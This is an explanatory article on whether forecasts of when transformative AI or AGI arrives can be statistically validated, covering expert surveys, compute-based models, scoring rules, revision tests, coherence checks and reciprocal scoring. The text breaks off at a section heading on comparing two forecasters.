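# Can AI Timeline Forecasts Be Statistically Validated, and What Track Record Would Count?

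## What does it mean to validate an AI timeline forecast?

An AI timeline forecast is a date, or a probability distribution over dates, for the arrival of a stated level of AI capability. The level that gets the most attention is transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Forecasters usually replace this with a more exact target, such as machines that outperform people at every task, or with "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a looser term for AI that can do most of the work people do. Such forecasts date back at least to 1972, when the AI researcher Donald Michie polled the audience of a lecture series in London. Most of them thought that something like human-level machine intelligence was fifty or more years away, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019).

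Checking such a forecast is harder than checking most others. A weather forecaster who gives a chance of rain every morning has issued more than 3,600 forecasts after ten years, and anyone can pull out the days on which she said 70% and count how many were wet. Transformative AI will arrive once at most, and people have not agreed that it has arrived. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, list the lack of any resolved forecast of AGI as a basic obstacle to judging the people who make them. (Resolution is the settling of a forecast question by a stated rule and source.)

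### What forecasters publish

One approach is to ask AI researchers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023, mainly about when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For the automation of every *occupation*, arguably the same event, the 50% date was 2116. The form of the question also affected the forecasts. The 50% point for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away when respondents had to name a year for a fixed probability, but 34 years away when they had to name a probability for a fixed year.

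Compute-based models start from hardware instead of opinion. The best known is the biological anchors model, which Ajeya Cotra wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2020. Cotra estimated how much computation it might take to train a transformative AI, using several biological anchors that range from the computation in a human brain to that in every nervous system across evolutionary history. She gave each anchor a weight and, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. Then she used trends in spending, chip prices and the efficiency of training methods to project how much computation a developer could afford in each future year. In the model, transformative AI becomes feasible once a developer can afford the computation required. The output is roughly the probability that transformative AI exists by each year, which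 Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* shows as a chart. That probability reached 50% in the early 2050s.

Trend extrapolation needs less theory. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluation group METR defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is expected to complete half the time. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A forecaster who extends that trend gets a task length for each future date. To get an arrival date, the forecaster must also choose the task length at which an AI counts as transformative, which the trend does not determine.

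Scenario writers commit to a single story. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, follows one path from the AI of 2025 to systems that automate AI research and improve very fast. Co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's own median when the writing began. He also said that adding detail makes a story more useful to think with but less likely to come true. The full scenario therefore has almost no chance of coming true in every detail, even if its dates turn out to be accurate.

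Panels and forecasting platforms collect probabilities and update them. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. Together, these figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 (80% times 50%). On the public platforms Metaculus and Manifold, people answer many separate questions, and the answers sometimes contradict each other. In June 2026, AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* listed an 80% chance of AGI before 2039 and a 78% chance of AGI before 2040. If both questions define AGI the same way, these probabilities can't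 both be right, because anything that happens before 2039 also happens before 2040.

### Four things "validated" can mean

A person who calls one of these forecasts validated may be making any of four claims.

The most obvious meaning of validation is that the forecast date proved right. No date forecast for transformative AI has done so yet, and a correct one would prove less than it seems to. In 1972, Michie's audience said human-level machine intelligence was fifty or more years away. It had not appeared by 2022, so they were right, but that alone doesn't show they were good forecasters.

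Another claim is that the forecaster's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the events they call 70% likely happen, and similarly for other probabilities. Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, so testing it requires many resolved questions. Metaculus has such a collection, and Sarma and colleagues describe its calibration there as strong, but warn that calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to AGI. Calibrated forecasts can also be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

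That's why a third claim matters, which is that the forecaster beats a baseline (a simple forecast such as "no change" or "the trend continues"). Whether the forecaster succeeds can depend on the choice of baseline. In April and May 2026, LEAP's panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon (the same measure as METR's 50% horizon, at a stricter success rate) that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The record at the start was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May METR added an Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so the experts had already beaten "no change". But if the 80% horizon doubles every seven months, as the 50% horizon did, it will rise from 1.5 hours in late April to about 3.4 hours by the end of December. Extending the trend therefore gives the same forecast as the experts, so no result could show that the experts were better than that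 baseline.

The last claim is that the forecasting method has worked on comparable problems. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) gives the best example. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the strongest chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this an exception among mostly poor AI forecasts. They suggest that it worked because chess has a widely accepted rating that puts people and programs on one scale, whereas high-level machine intelligence had no such measure. Whether the chess success supports a timeline forecast depends on how comparable one thinks the two problems are, which is a judgement that statistics cannot settle.

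A forecast can do well on one of these counts and badly on another, as Cotra's did. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander, argues that most of her premises held up. Progress did come from more computation, and her estimates of spending and chip prices were close. But she was wrong about the efficiency of training methods. Mostly for that reason, effective compute (the amount of computation, adjusted for how efficiently developers use it) grew about 10.7-fold a year, while her model implied 3.6-fold. The post describes the distance to AGI as roughly twelve orders of magnitude. Crossing it would take about 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold, a difference of about a decade that comes mostly from one wrong input.

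Alexander thinks the method did rather well but that the headline date looks about twenty years too late. If transformative AI arrived around 2030, that alone would not show that Cotra's *probabilities* were bad, because she gave dates that early a chance of slightly under 10%, and events that unlikely do sometimes happen.

Forecast accuracy also varies by topic. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

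### Scoring a probability

Comparing forecasters who give probabilities requires a rule that turns a probability and an outcome into a number. Two rules are standard. Both use *p*, the probability the forecaster gave, and *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Log score = ln *p* if the event happened, ln(1 − *p*) if it did not

A Brier score ranges from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). A log score is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance gets a Brier score of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. The log scores are ln 0.8 = −0.22 and ln 0.2 = −1.61, respectively.

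| Probability given | Brier, event happens | Brier, it doesn't | Log, event happens | Log, it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.90 | −0.05 | −3.00 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

The Brier and log scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. If an event doesn't happen, having forecast it at 99% instead of 95% hardly changes the Brier score but lowers the log score by 1.6 points. A forecaster who says 100% and is wrong gets a log score of minus infinity.

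Both are *proper* scoring rules, which means forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If the true probability is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected Brier score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when *p* = *q*. If the true probability is 80%, forecasting 80% gives an expected score of 0.16, and exaggerating to 99% worsens it to about 0.20.

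Whether a Brier score of 0.16 shows skill depends on the baseline. It is better than the 0.25 a forecaster gets by assigning 50% to every event. But if 80% of events of that kind happen, a forecaster who knows only that rate and assigns 80% every time also scores 0.16.

These averages need many events, because on a single question the best score always goes to whoever gave the highest probability to the actual outcome. If the 80% event happens, a forecaster who honestly said 80% scores 0.04, while one who exaggerated and said 100% gets a perfect zero.

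*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 survey in Grace's series, in which 352 researchers together gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving within nine years. It did not arrive in that time, an outcome to which the researchers had given 90%. A sceptic who gave arrival a 1% chance would have given that outcome 99%. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable one forecaster made the observed outcome than another did, is 0.99 / 0.90, or 1.1 in the sceptic's favour, which is very weak evidence. Against an enthusiast who had said 50%, the ratio is 1.8 in the researchers' favour. For comparison, one toss that lands heads favours "this coin has two heads" over "this coin is fair" by a ratio of 2, and few people would conclude from one toss that the coin was rigged. Arrival would have been stronger evidence, favouring the researchers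 over the sceptic by ten to one.

Splitting the forecast into questions about arrival by 2027, by 2028, by 2029 and so on produces more scores but doesn't help validate it, because a single arrival date settles all the questions. A forecaster who is badly wrong about one year will probably also be wrong about the years next to it.

### Testing on the past

Forecasters can test their methods on past data, but they risk testing a forecasting model on the same data that shaped it. Data are *in-sample* if the forecaster used them to build or choose the model, and *out-of-sample* otherwise. METR found its seven-month doubling by fitting a line to AI models from 2019 to 2025, so the line's close fit to those models is in-sample and unsurprising. AI models from 2026 would provide an out-of-sample test.

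A *backtest* tests a method on past data as though someone had used it at the time. An analyst might hide everything after 2022, fit a trend to earlier AI models, extend it to 2025, and only then look at what happened. Done strictly, this is an out-of-sample test. But the analyst already knows roughly how those years went. If a straight line misses and she then tries a curve and reports that it did well, the held-back years have helped her choose the curve, so they are now in-sample even though she didn't fit the curve to them.

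Alexander reports that a later version of Cotra's model that uses the measured growth rates gives AGI in 2030. He finds this encouraging, and it does show that most of the original error came from one or two inputs. But it isn't a successful prediction, because the corrected inputs come from the same years the repaired model now accounts for.

### Unvalidated extrapolation, or the best judgement available?

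Some critics think timeline forecasting fails at this step. In *The Validation Crisis*, Saks (2026) draws on his experience in algorithmic trading, where he repeatedly built strategies that performed very well on past data but failed proper tests. He sees the same pattern in the major timeline forecasts, where forecasters measure something over a period, fit a curve, extend it, and report an interval that ignores how many other curves they could have chosen. He writes that such methods "would not survive scrutiny in any mature quantitative discipline".

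Saks then tested his own claim. Before doing the calculation, he predicted that his correction would widen the interval around one well-known forecast by a factor of at least 2.3, but the result was 1.285. He blames his expectation and stands by the method. A widening of less than 30% is small given how serious his criticism is, although the calculation depends on how many alternatives the forecaster tried, which forecasters rarely disclose.

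Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, finds that the data are also weak. Only seven of the 62 AI systems in the paper's audit had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon, so there is little evidence about how the two are related. METR alone supplied 73% of the quantitative results, so if its tasks are unrepresentative, most of the evidence is unrepresentative in the same way. Costa concludes that a forecast that gives a date is partly a claim about the measuring instrument it relies on, but does not conclude that forecasting is impossible.

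The people who make and use these forecasts concede much of this. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI but may lack skill at forecasting, and that their predictions are one piece of evidence, not a reliable guide to the truth. They defend using the forecasts because decisions have to rest on something. Someone who rejects every forecast still acts on a view of when advanced AI will come, but nobody can check that view because it is unstated. Alexander adds that a flawed model could be wrong in either direction. If its median is in the 2050s, AGI might come much *sooner*, which now seems to be how Cotra's forecast erred. He would let such forecasts change his view slightly.

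No one has scored a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, and no one can until it arrives or a deadline passes. Critics are right about that, but their objection doesn't extend to the shorter-term predictions forecasters make along the way. In a 2020 exercise by Gruetzemacher and colleagues to develop a research agenda for the field, participants ranked the validation of partly unresolved forecasts among the highest priorities. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee had already taken a step toward this two years earlier, when they surveyed people at AI conferences and included four questions that would resolve within about three years. Among these were whether largely self-driving cars would be available by the end of 2019 and fully self-driving ones by the end of 2021. Answers to such questions can be checked, but four are too few to distinguish a good forecaster from a lucky one.

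## What can be tested before transformative AI arrives?

Testers can start scoring a timeline forecast before its outcome is known. A published probability distribution over dates implies a probability that transformative AI won't arrive by any given year, and some of those years have already passed. Statisticians call this kind of observation *censored*. When a medical trial ends with some patients still alive, they use the fact that those patients survived at least that long. Testers can also examine how forecasters change their minds, whether their answers are consistent, and how well they predict one another.

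### Scoring a forecast that is still open

The log score needs only a small change to cover censored forecasts:

Log score = ln *f*(*t*) if the event happened at time *t*

Log score = ln(1 − *F*(*T*)) if it has not happened by time *T*

*F*(*T*) is the probability the forecaster gave to arrival by time *T*, and *f*(*t*) is the probability density at *t*, meaning the probability per unit of time around *t*. If a forecaster spreads a 10% chance evenly over one year, the density is 0.10 per year throughout that year.

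Suppose that at the start of 2026 forecaster A gave a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by the end of the year, and forecaster B gave 50%. If it doesn't arrive, A's log score is ln 0.9 = −0.11 and B's is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8 to 1 in A's favour. If it does arrive, and both forecasters spread their probability evenly over the year, the densities are 0.10 and 0.50 and the ratio is 5 to 1 in B's favour. A reader who began by giving A and B equal weight should give A 64% of the weight after a year without an arrival, or B 83% after an arrival.

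Evidence from years in which transformative AI doesn't arrive also adds up slowly. Suppose two other forecasters give arrival a 2% and a 10% chance, respectively, in each year that it hasn't already happened. After ten years without an arrival, the likelihood ratio is 2.3 to 1 in favour of the 2% forecaster. It takes 35 such years to reach 20 to 1.

The score also doesn't depend on what a forecaster said about dates after *T*. Two people who both gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 get the same score if it doesn't arrive by then, even if one has a median of 2035 and the other a median of 2100. The median, which is usually the most publicized number, may therefore go untested for decades.

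*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil, who disagree about whether an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gives this a probability of about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. If 2029 begins without such systems, the evidence will favour Erdil by at least 1.6 to 1, and if they have arrived, it will favour Kokotajlo by at least 2.5 to 1. Their headline dates are much further apart, since Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. But the two men agree that their probabilities for 2029, which the next two years can test, are not hugely different.

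### Deciding whether it has arrived

This arithmetic assumes that people can agree on whether the event has happened. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast a range of threats to humanity. For one question on AGI, the organisers named a judge to settle whether it had happened. Participants forecast whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave this 1% and domain experts 9%. If Bostrom affirms it, the evidence favours the domain experts by 9 to 1, though there were only five of them. If he doesn't, it favours the superforecasters by 0.99 / 0.91, which is less than 1.1 to 1.

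Naming Bostrom as the judge makes the question easier to settle, but forecasters then have to predict how cautious he is as well as how fast AI will improve. In September 2025 he told an interviewer that the world was "on the track towards" AGI (Al-Sibai, 2025, *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*). Because that remark describes only a direction, he could repeat it for another ten years without settling the question.

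In June 2026 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said on Joe Rogan's podcast that AI had crossed the AGI threshold about three months earlier, according to *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago'* (Hale, 2026). Five months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) still forecast when AI would be able to automate all white-collar work, so its authors clearly thought AI couldn't do this yet. If forecasters A and B are scored on when AGI arrives, B wins by 5 to 1 with Andreessen as the judge. With Lifland as the judge, A wins by 1.8 to 1 if nothing changes before the year ends. The choice of judge changes the odds between A and B by a factor of nine, although both judges are looking at the same AI systems.

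A longer list of criteria helps, up to a point. Another XPT question defined "advanced AI" as a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test with judges actively trying to expose it, answer expert questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. The median date was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. Checking these criteria doesn't require philosophical judgment, but someone has to run all four tests on one system and publish the results. If no developer bothers with the *Montezuma's Revenge* test, the question could stay open long after a capable enough system exists.

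Different definitions also make forecasters look further apart than they are. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists a January 2023 forecast by Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters, that gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030. The superforecasters gave it 1%, so if both groups were forecasting the same event, its arrival by 2030 would favor Samotsvety by 31 to 1. But Samotsvety were forecasting a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a very capable person with experts on call. If such a system existed by 2030 but Bostrom still declined to call it AGI, both groups would have done well.

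The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel uses a vote instead of a single judge to decide whether AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI for panelists as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists then forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. A vote is less erratic than one person's opinion. However, the panelists are forecasting their own future votes, and the "every occupation" requirement makes it easy for a reluctant member to keep voting no.

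AI companies' own predictions are often even harder to score. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects that prediction to have clearly failed by mid-2027, but describes two obstacles to scoring it. If Anthropic did not quickly release its strongest systems, outsiders might learn late that the prediction had come true. The scoring formula also needs a probability, and it is unclear what probability Anthropic had in mind because only some of its statements sound like more than 50%.

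Even careful modellers can fail to specify what they are forecasting. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, admitted that it had not been clear about whether it was forecasting what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. Its documentation implied the first, while some of its authors were assuming the second. The group has now chosen the second, so its forecasts apply only if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. That is a reasonable thing to forecast, but if 2030 passes without transformative AI, whoever judges the forecast will also have to decide whether governments or companies slowed development enough to void it.

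### Testing how forecasters change their minds

Revisions to a forecast can reveal mistakes before the event happens. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of AGI by 2040 and knows that next month's news will change it to either 50% or 20%. For 30% to be right today, the chance of moving up must be one in three, because 1/3 × 50% + 2/3 × 20% = 30%. If she thinks an upward move is more likely than that, her forecast should already be above 30%. A forecast must equal the average of the values it might take later, weighted by their likelihood, so nobody should be able to predict whether it will rise or fall on average.

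The economist William Nordhaus turned this into a test in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987). He checked whether one revision to a forecast of an event helped to predict the next revision to that forecast. If a forecaster's upward revisions tend to follow upward revisions, she is reacting too slowly, since she could have made part of the later revision earlier.

Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin added a test of how *much* beliefs move, in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). Their measure of movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability *p*, and their measure of uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*). For a forecaster who updates correctly, the two are linked:

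Expected movement = expected fall in uncertainty

A forecaster who starts at 20% has an uncertainty of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. That falls to zero once the question resolves, so she should expect a total movement, measured as the sum of her squared changes, of 0.16. If she goes from 20% to 50%, back to 20%, up to 50% and back to 20%, she has already moved by 4 × 0.3² = 0.36 and is no less uncertain. This looks like overreaction, though she might have had an unusual run of news. Across many questions, a forecaster who keeps moving more than expected is probably reacting to noise.

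Both tests apply to the probability of a fixed event, such as "AGI by the end of 2040", but not to the median date, which is what most forecasters publish. Suppose a forecaster believes at the start of 2026 that if AGI hasn't arrived by the start of a given year, it has a 5% chance of arriving during that year. Her median is about 13.5 years away, in mid-2039. After a year without AGI, she still believes this, so her median is still 13.5 years away, in mid-2040. After ten years without AGI, it will be mid-2049. She would always put AGI about 13.5 years away, but she would have made no mistake.

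By contrast, her probability for the fixed date should not change on average. She starts with a 53.7% chance of AGI by the end of 2040. If AGI does not arrive in 2026, which she considers 95% likely, her probability falls to 51.2%. If it does arrive, her probability rises to 100%. The weighted average is 0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 51.2% = 53.7%.

Years passing without transformative AI can therefore be enough to move a forecaster's median later, but if it moves earlier, she has either learned something or reconsidered what she already knew.

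### What the published revisions show

Most published medians have moved earlier. In Katja Grace's series of surveys of AI researchers, the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in the 2022 survey, according to figures that one XPT team cited in its written reasoning. In the 2023 survey it was 2047. The 10% date moved later, from about 2025 in the 2016 survey to 2027 in the 2023 survey. These shifts are compatible because the years just after 2016 passed without an arrival, which ruled out the earliest dates, while progress made the 2030s and 2040s look more likely. But each survey had a different set of respondents, so the changes don't show how individuals revised their forecasts.

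Hadshar reports that one forecaster, Ajeya Cotra, gave a median for transformative AI of 2050 in 2020 and 2040 in 2022. If she had learned only that it hadn't arrived in those two years, her median would have moved slightly later, so new evidence or new thinking accounts for a little more than the full ten-year change. However, a single revision can't show a pattern.

Longer histories are rare. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives two, for Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The table below shows some of their median dates for AGI. The April 2026 figures are based on the shift of about a year and a half that the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports for both men.

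| When stated | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | not known |
| November 2020 | 2030 | not known |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The AI Futures Project's new model of December 2025 drew attention because its forecast dates were later. One reader wrote to the group that he had lost some trust in it because the delay from 2027 to 2031 was so drastic. Several newspapers made a similar comparison. It was misleading because 2027 had been the group's single most likely year, while the new dates were medians. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 between April 2025 and January 2026, a shift of roughly two and a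 half years. If he had assumed a constant yearly chance of AGI, his median would have moved by only about nine months, the time that had passed, so the rest of the shift was a change of mind.

The forecast dates moved earlier again in 2026. The April update moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. A company with an automated coder would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The August update shortened the timelines slightly, and the November update shortened them much more. In November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

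Lifland's forecast history allows a rough version of Nordhaus's test for whether forecasters react too slowly. Leaving out the slight change in August, his median for AGI moved nine times between 2021 and November 2026: five times earlier, then twice later, then twice earlier. Six of the last eight moves were in the same direction as the one before. If the direction of each move were decided by a fair coin toss, six or more matches out of eight would happen about 14% of the time. This is only weak evidence that he could have moved further at each step.

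The records are also less reliable than they look in a table. Kokotajlo's 2050 median is a guess based on his having given 40% by 2040. His November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return", while a later one was for automating remote jobs. Lifland no longer remembers exactly why he changed his forecast in January 2024. Some revisions don't reflect any news. In a comment on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one reader placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then corrected himself after looking more closely at his numbers and remarked that his views weren't very stable on reflection.

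But the biggest problem is that forecasters revise in response to the same news. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland revised their forecasts by similar amounts, largely because of the same METR measurements of the same new AI models. In November all the authors revised together, and the biggest reason was a single METR report. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% under their most aggressive model. Treating each author's revision as separate evidence of slow updating would count one surprise several times.

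The same goes for the earlier shortening. Cotra, the surveyed researchers, Kokotajlo, Lifland and the Metaculus forecasters were all watching the same language models improve. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the advocacy website If Anyone Builds It, points out that Metaculus's date moved another four years earlier in 2023, to 2033, and concludes that fast progress has repeatedly surprised forecasters. Repeated surprises in one direction could mean that forecasters updated too slowly, or that AI improved faster than anyone had reason to expect, and there has been only one run of AI progress with which to tell these explanations apart. A platform's median can also move without anyone changing their mind, if different people start forecasting there. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that Metaculus seems to attract people unusually interested in AI.

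A better design is to ask the same people the same question about a fixed date. In the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters to forecast AI's impact by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of all the forecasters, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. This design removes the problems of changing respondents and receding medians, but all 264 people lived through the same nine months of events, so their revisions are not independent. To test whether revisions are predictable, the institute would need to repeat the question over many periods and see whether the forecasts keep rising.

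A forecaster can pass a revision test and still be useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning makes no predictable revisions, and her forecasts even show the right amount of movement.

### Checking whether the answers fit together

Some mistakes can be found immediately, because two of a forecaster's answers can't both be right. In the best-known case, the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for machines that can do every *task* and in 2116 for the full automation of labour, meaning every *occupation*. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, but it is 69 years later. Making the answers consistent would require moving at least one date by 34.5 years or more.

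Nobody knows whether to adjust the date from the "occupation" question or the one from the "task" question. "Occupation" may make people think of judges and nannies, whom society might not want to replace, even though the question is about what machines can do. "Task" may make them think of benchmarks. The same survey also found a 17-year difference between asking for a year and asking for a probability, which such associations can't explain because the event was the same in both versions. Readers treated a smaller change, the 12-year shift in this series' median between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as big news about AI.

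The XPT's participants did no better. Hadshar compares their answers to a survey sent after the tournament. One definition of transformative AI was a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%. Domain experts gave this a 15% chance by 2070, but gave growth of that size a 5% chance by 2100. The second probability should be at least as high as the first, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Superforecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale, with 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100.

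These figures are medians, but taking medians can't create such a reversal. If every person in a group gives the later date at least as high a probability as the earlier one, the group's median will also be at least as high for the later date. Hadshar reports answers from 23 domain experts and 78 superforecasters for both questions. If the same people answered both, some of them must have contradicted themselves.

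Answers also depended on whether people were asked for a probability or for agreement with a statement. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI a chance of 50% or more by 2070, but about 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years (by the end of 2072). Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. The two extra years can't explain these gaps. Many people seem more willing to agree with a statement about AGI than to give it a high probability.

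A coherence test is only as strong as the logical link between the two questions it compares. When analysts put the superforecasters' XPT answers into Cotra's model as inputs, the model gave about a 35% chance that a developer could afford to train transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly about transformative AI by 2070, superforecasters said 3.8%. These answers don't contradict each other, because the superforecasters had never accepted Cotra's model and because affording the computation is a different event from 15% growth. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended, as one might expect, to forecast higher benchmark scores. Yet someone can consistently expect high scores and a late arrival if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to the abilities that matter.

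Where that link is strict, a contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but consistency does much less to show that the answers are right. A person who gives transformative AI a 1% chance by every date from 2030 to 2100 is consistent, and so is one who gives it 99%.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

A forecast that can't be scored against the outcome might still be scored against other people's forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly, because feedback about accuracy comes slowly and good stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The alternative is *reciprocal scoring*, in which each forecaster predicts what other forecasters will say and scores better the closer the prediction is.

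Scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's answers can still encourage accuracy. They can't agree on an answer in advance, so each has to work out which number the others are most likely to reach. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if they all expect one another to aim for accuracy, they will naturally converge on the most accurate answer. Each forecaster then has a reason to look at the evidence, because the others are looking at it too.

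*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on questions that did resolve. Some forecasters were randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring and others to a proper scoring rule based on actual outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try, but it can't show that the method works for AGI, because accuracy can only be tested on questions whose answers are known.

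The XPT used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions, including those on AGI. Under this scoring, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050. In the follow-up survey, which had no scoring, they gave a 13% chance of AGI itself by 2070, even though that deadline was twenty years later. The incentive may have made them think harder, or the mention of Bostrom may have changed the question. Because the tournament and the survey differed in both scoring and wording, comparing them can't show how much each contributed to the gap.

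Reciprocal scoring also makes agreement less informative, because it rewards forecasters for agreeing. The spread of superforecasters' answers to the Bostrom question fell by 42% during the tournament, but this may reflect that reward rather than persuasion by the evidence. The spread among domain experts tripled under the same rules, although there were only five of them, so one person who didn't move with the others could account for most of the increase.

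Reciprocal scoring fails when the whole group shares a mistake. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July. A participant who privately thought the chance was 20% would have earned a Brier score of 0.64 for saying so, compared with 0.95 for the group's answer, where lower is better. Under reciprocal scoring, her best move would have been to submit 2.3% instead.

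## How many resolved questions separate skill from luck?

A forecaster who gave the Olympiad gold medal a 20% chance might have understood something about AI and mathematics that the superforecasters missed, or she might say 20% about every impressive AI milestone. We can't tell which from one question. How many questions we need depends on how much better she really is and how much the scores vary by luck.

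Forecasting skill seems to be real and fairly stable. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021), in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, report that past accuracy predicts a forecaster's later accuracy better than any other factor, including intelligence. But past accuracy is hard to measure well.

### Comparing two forecasters on the same questions

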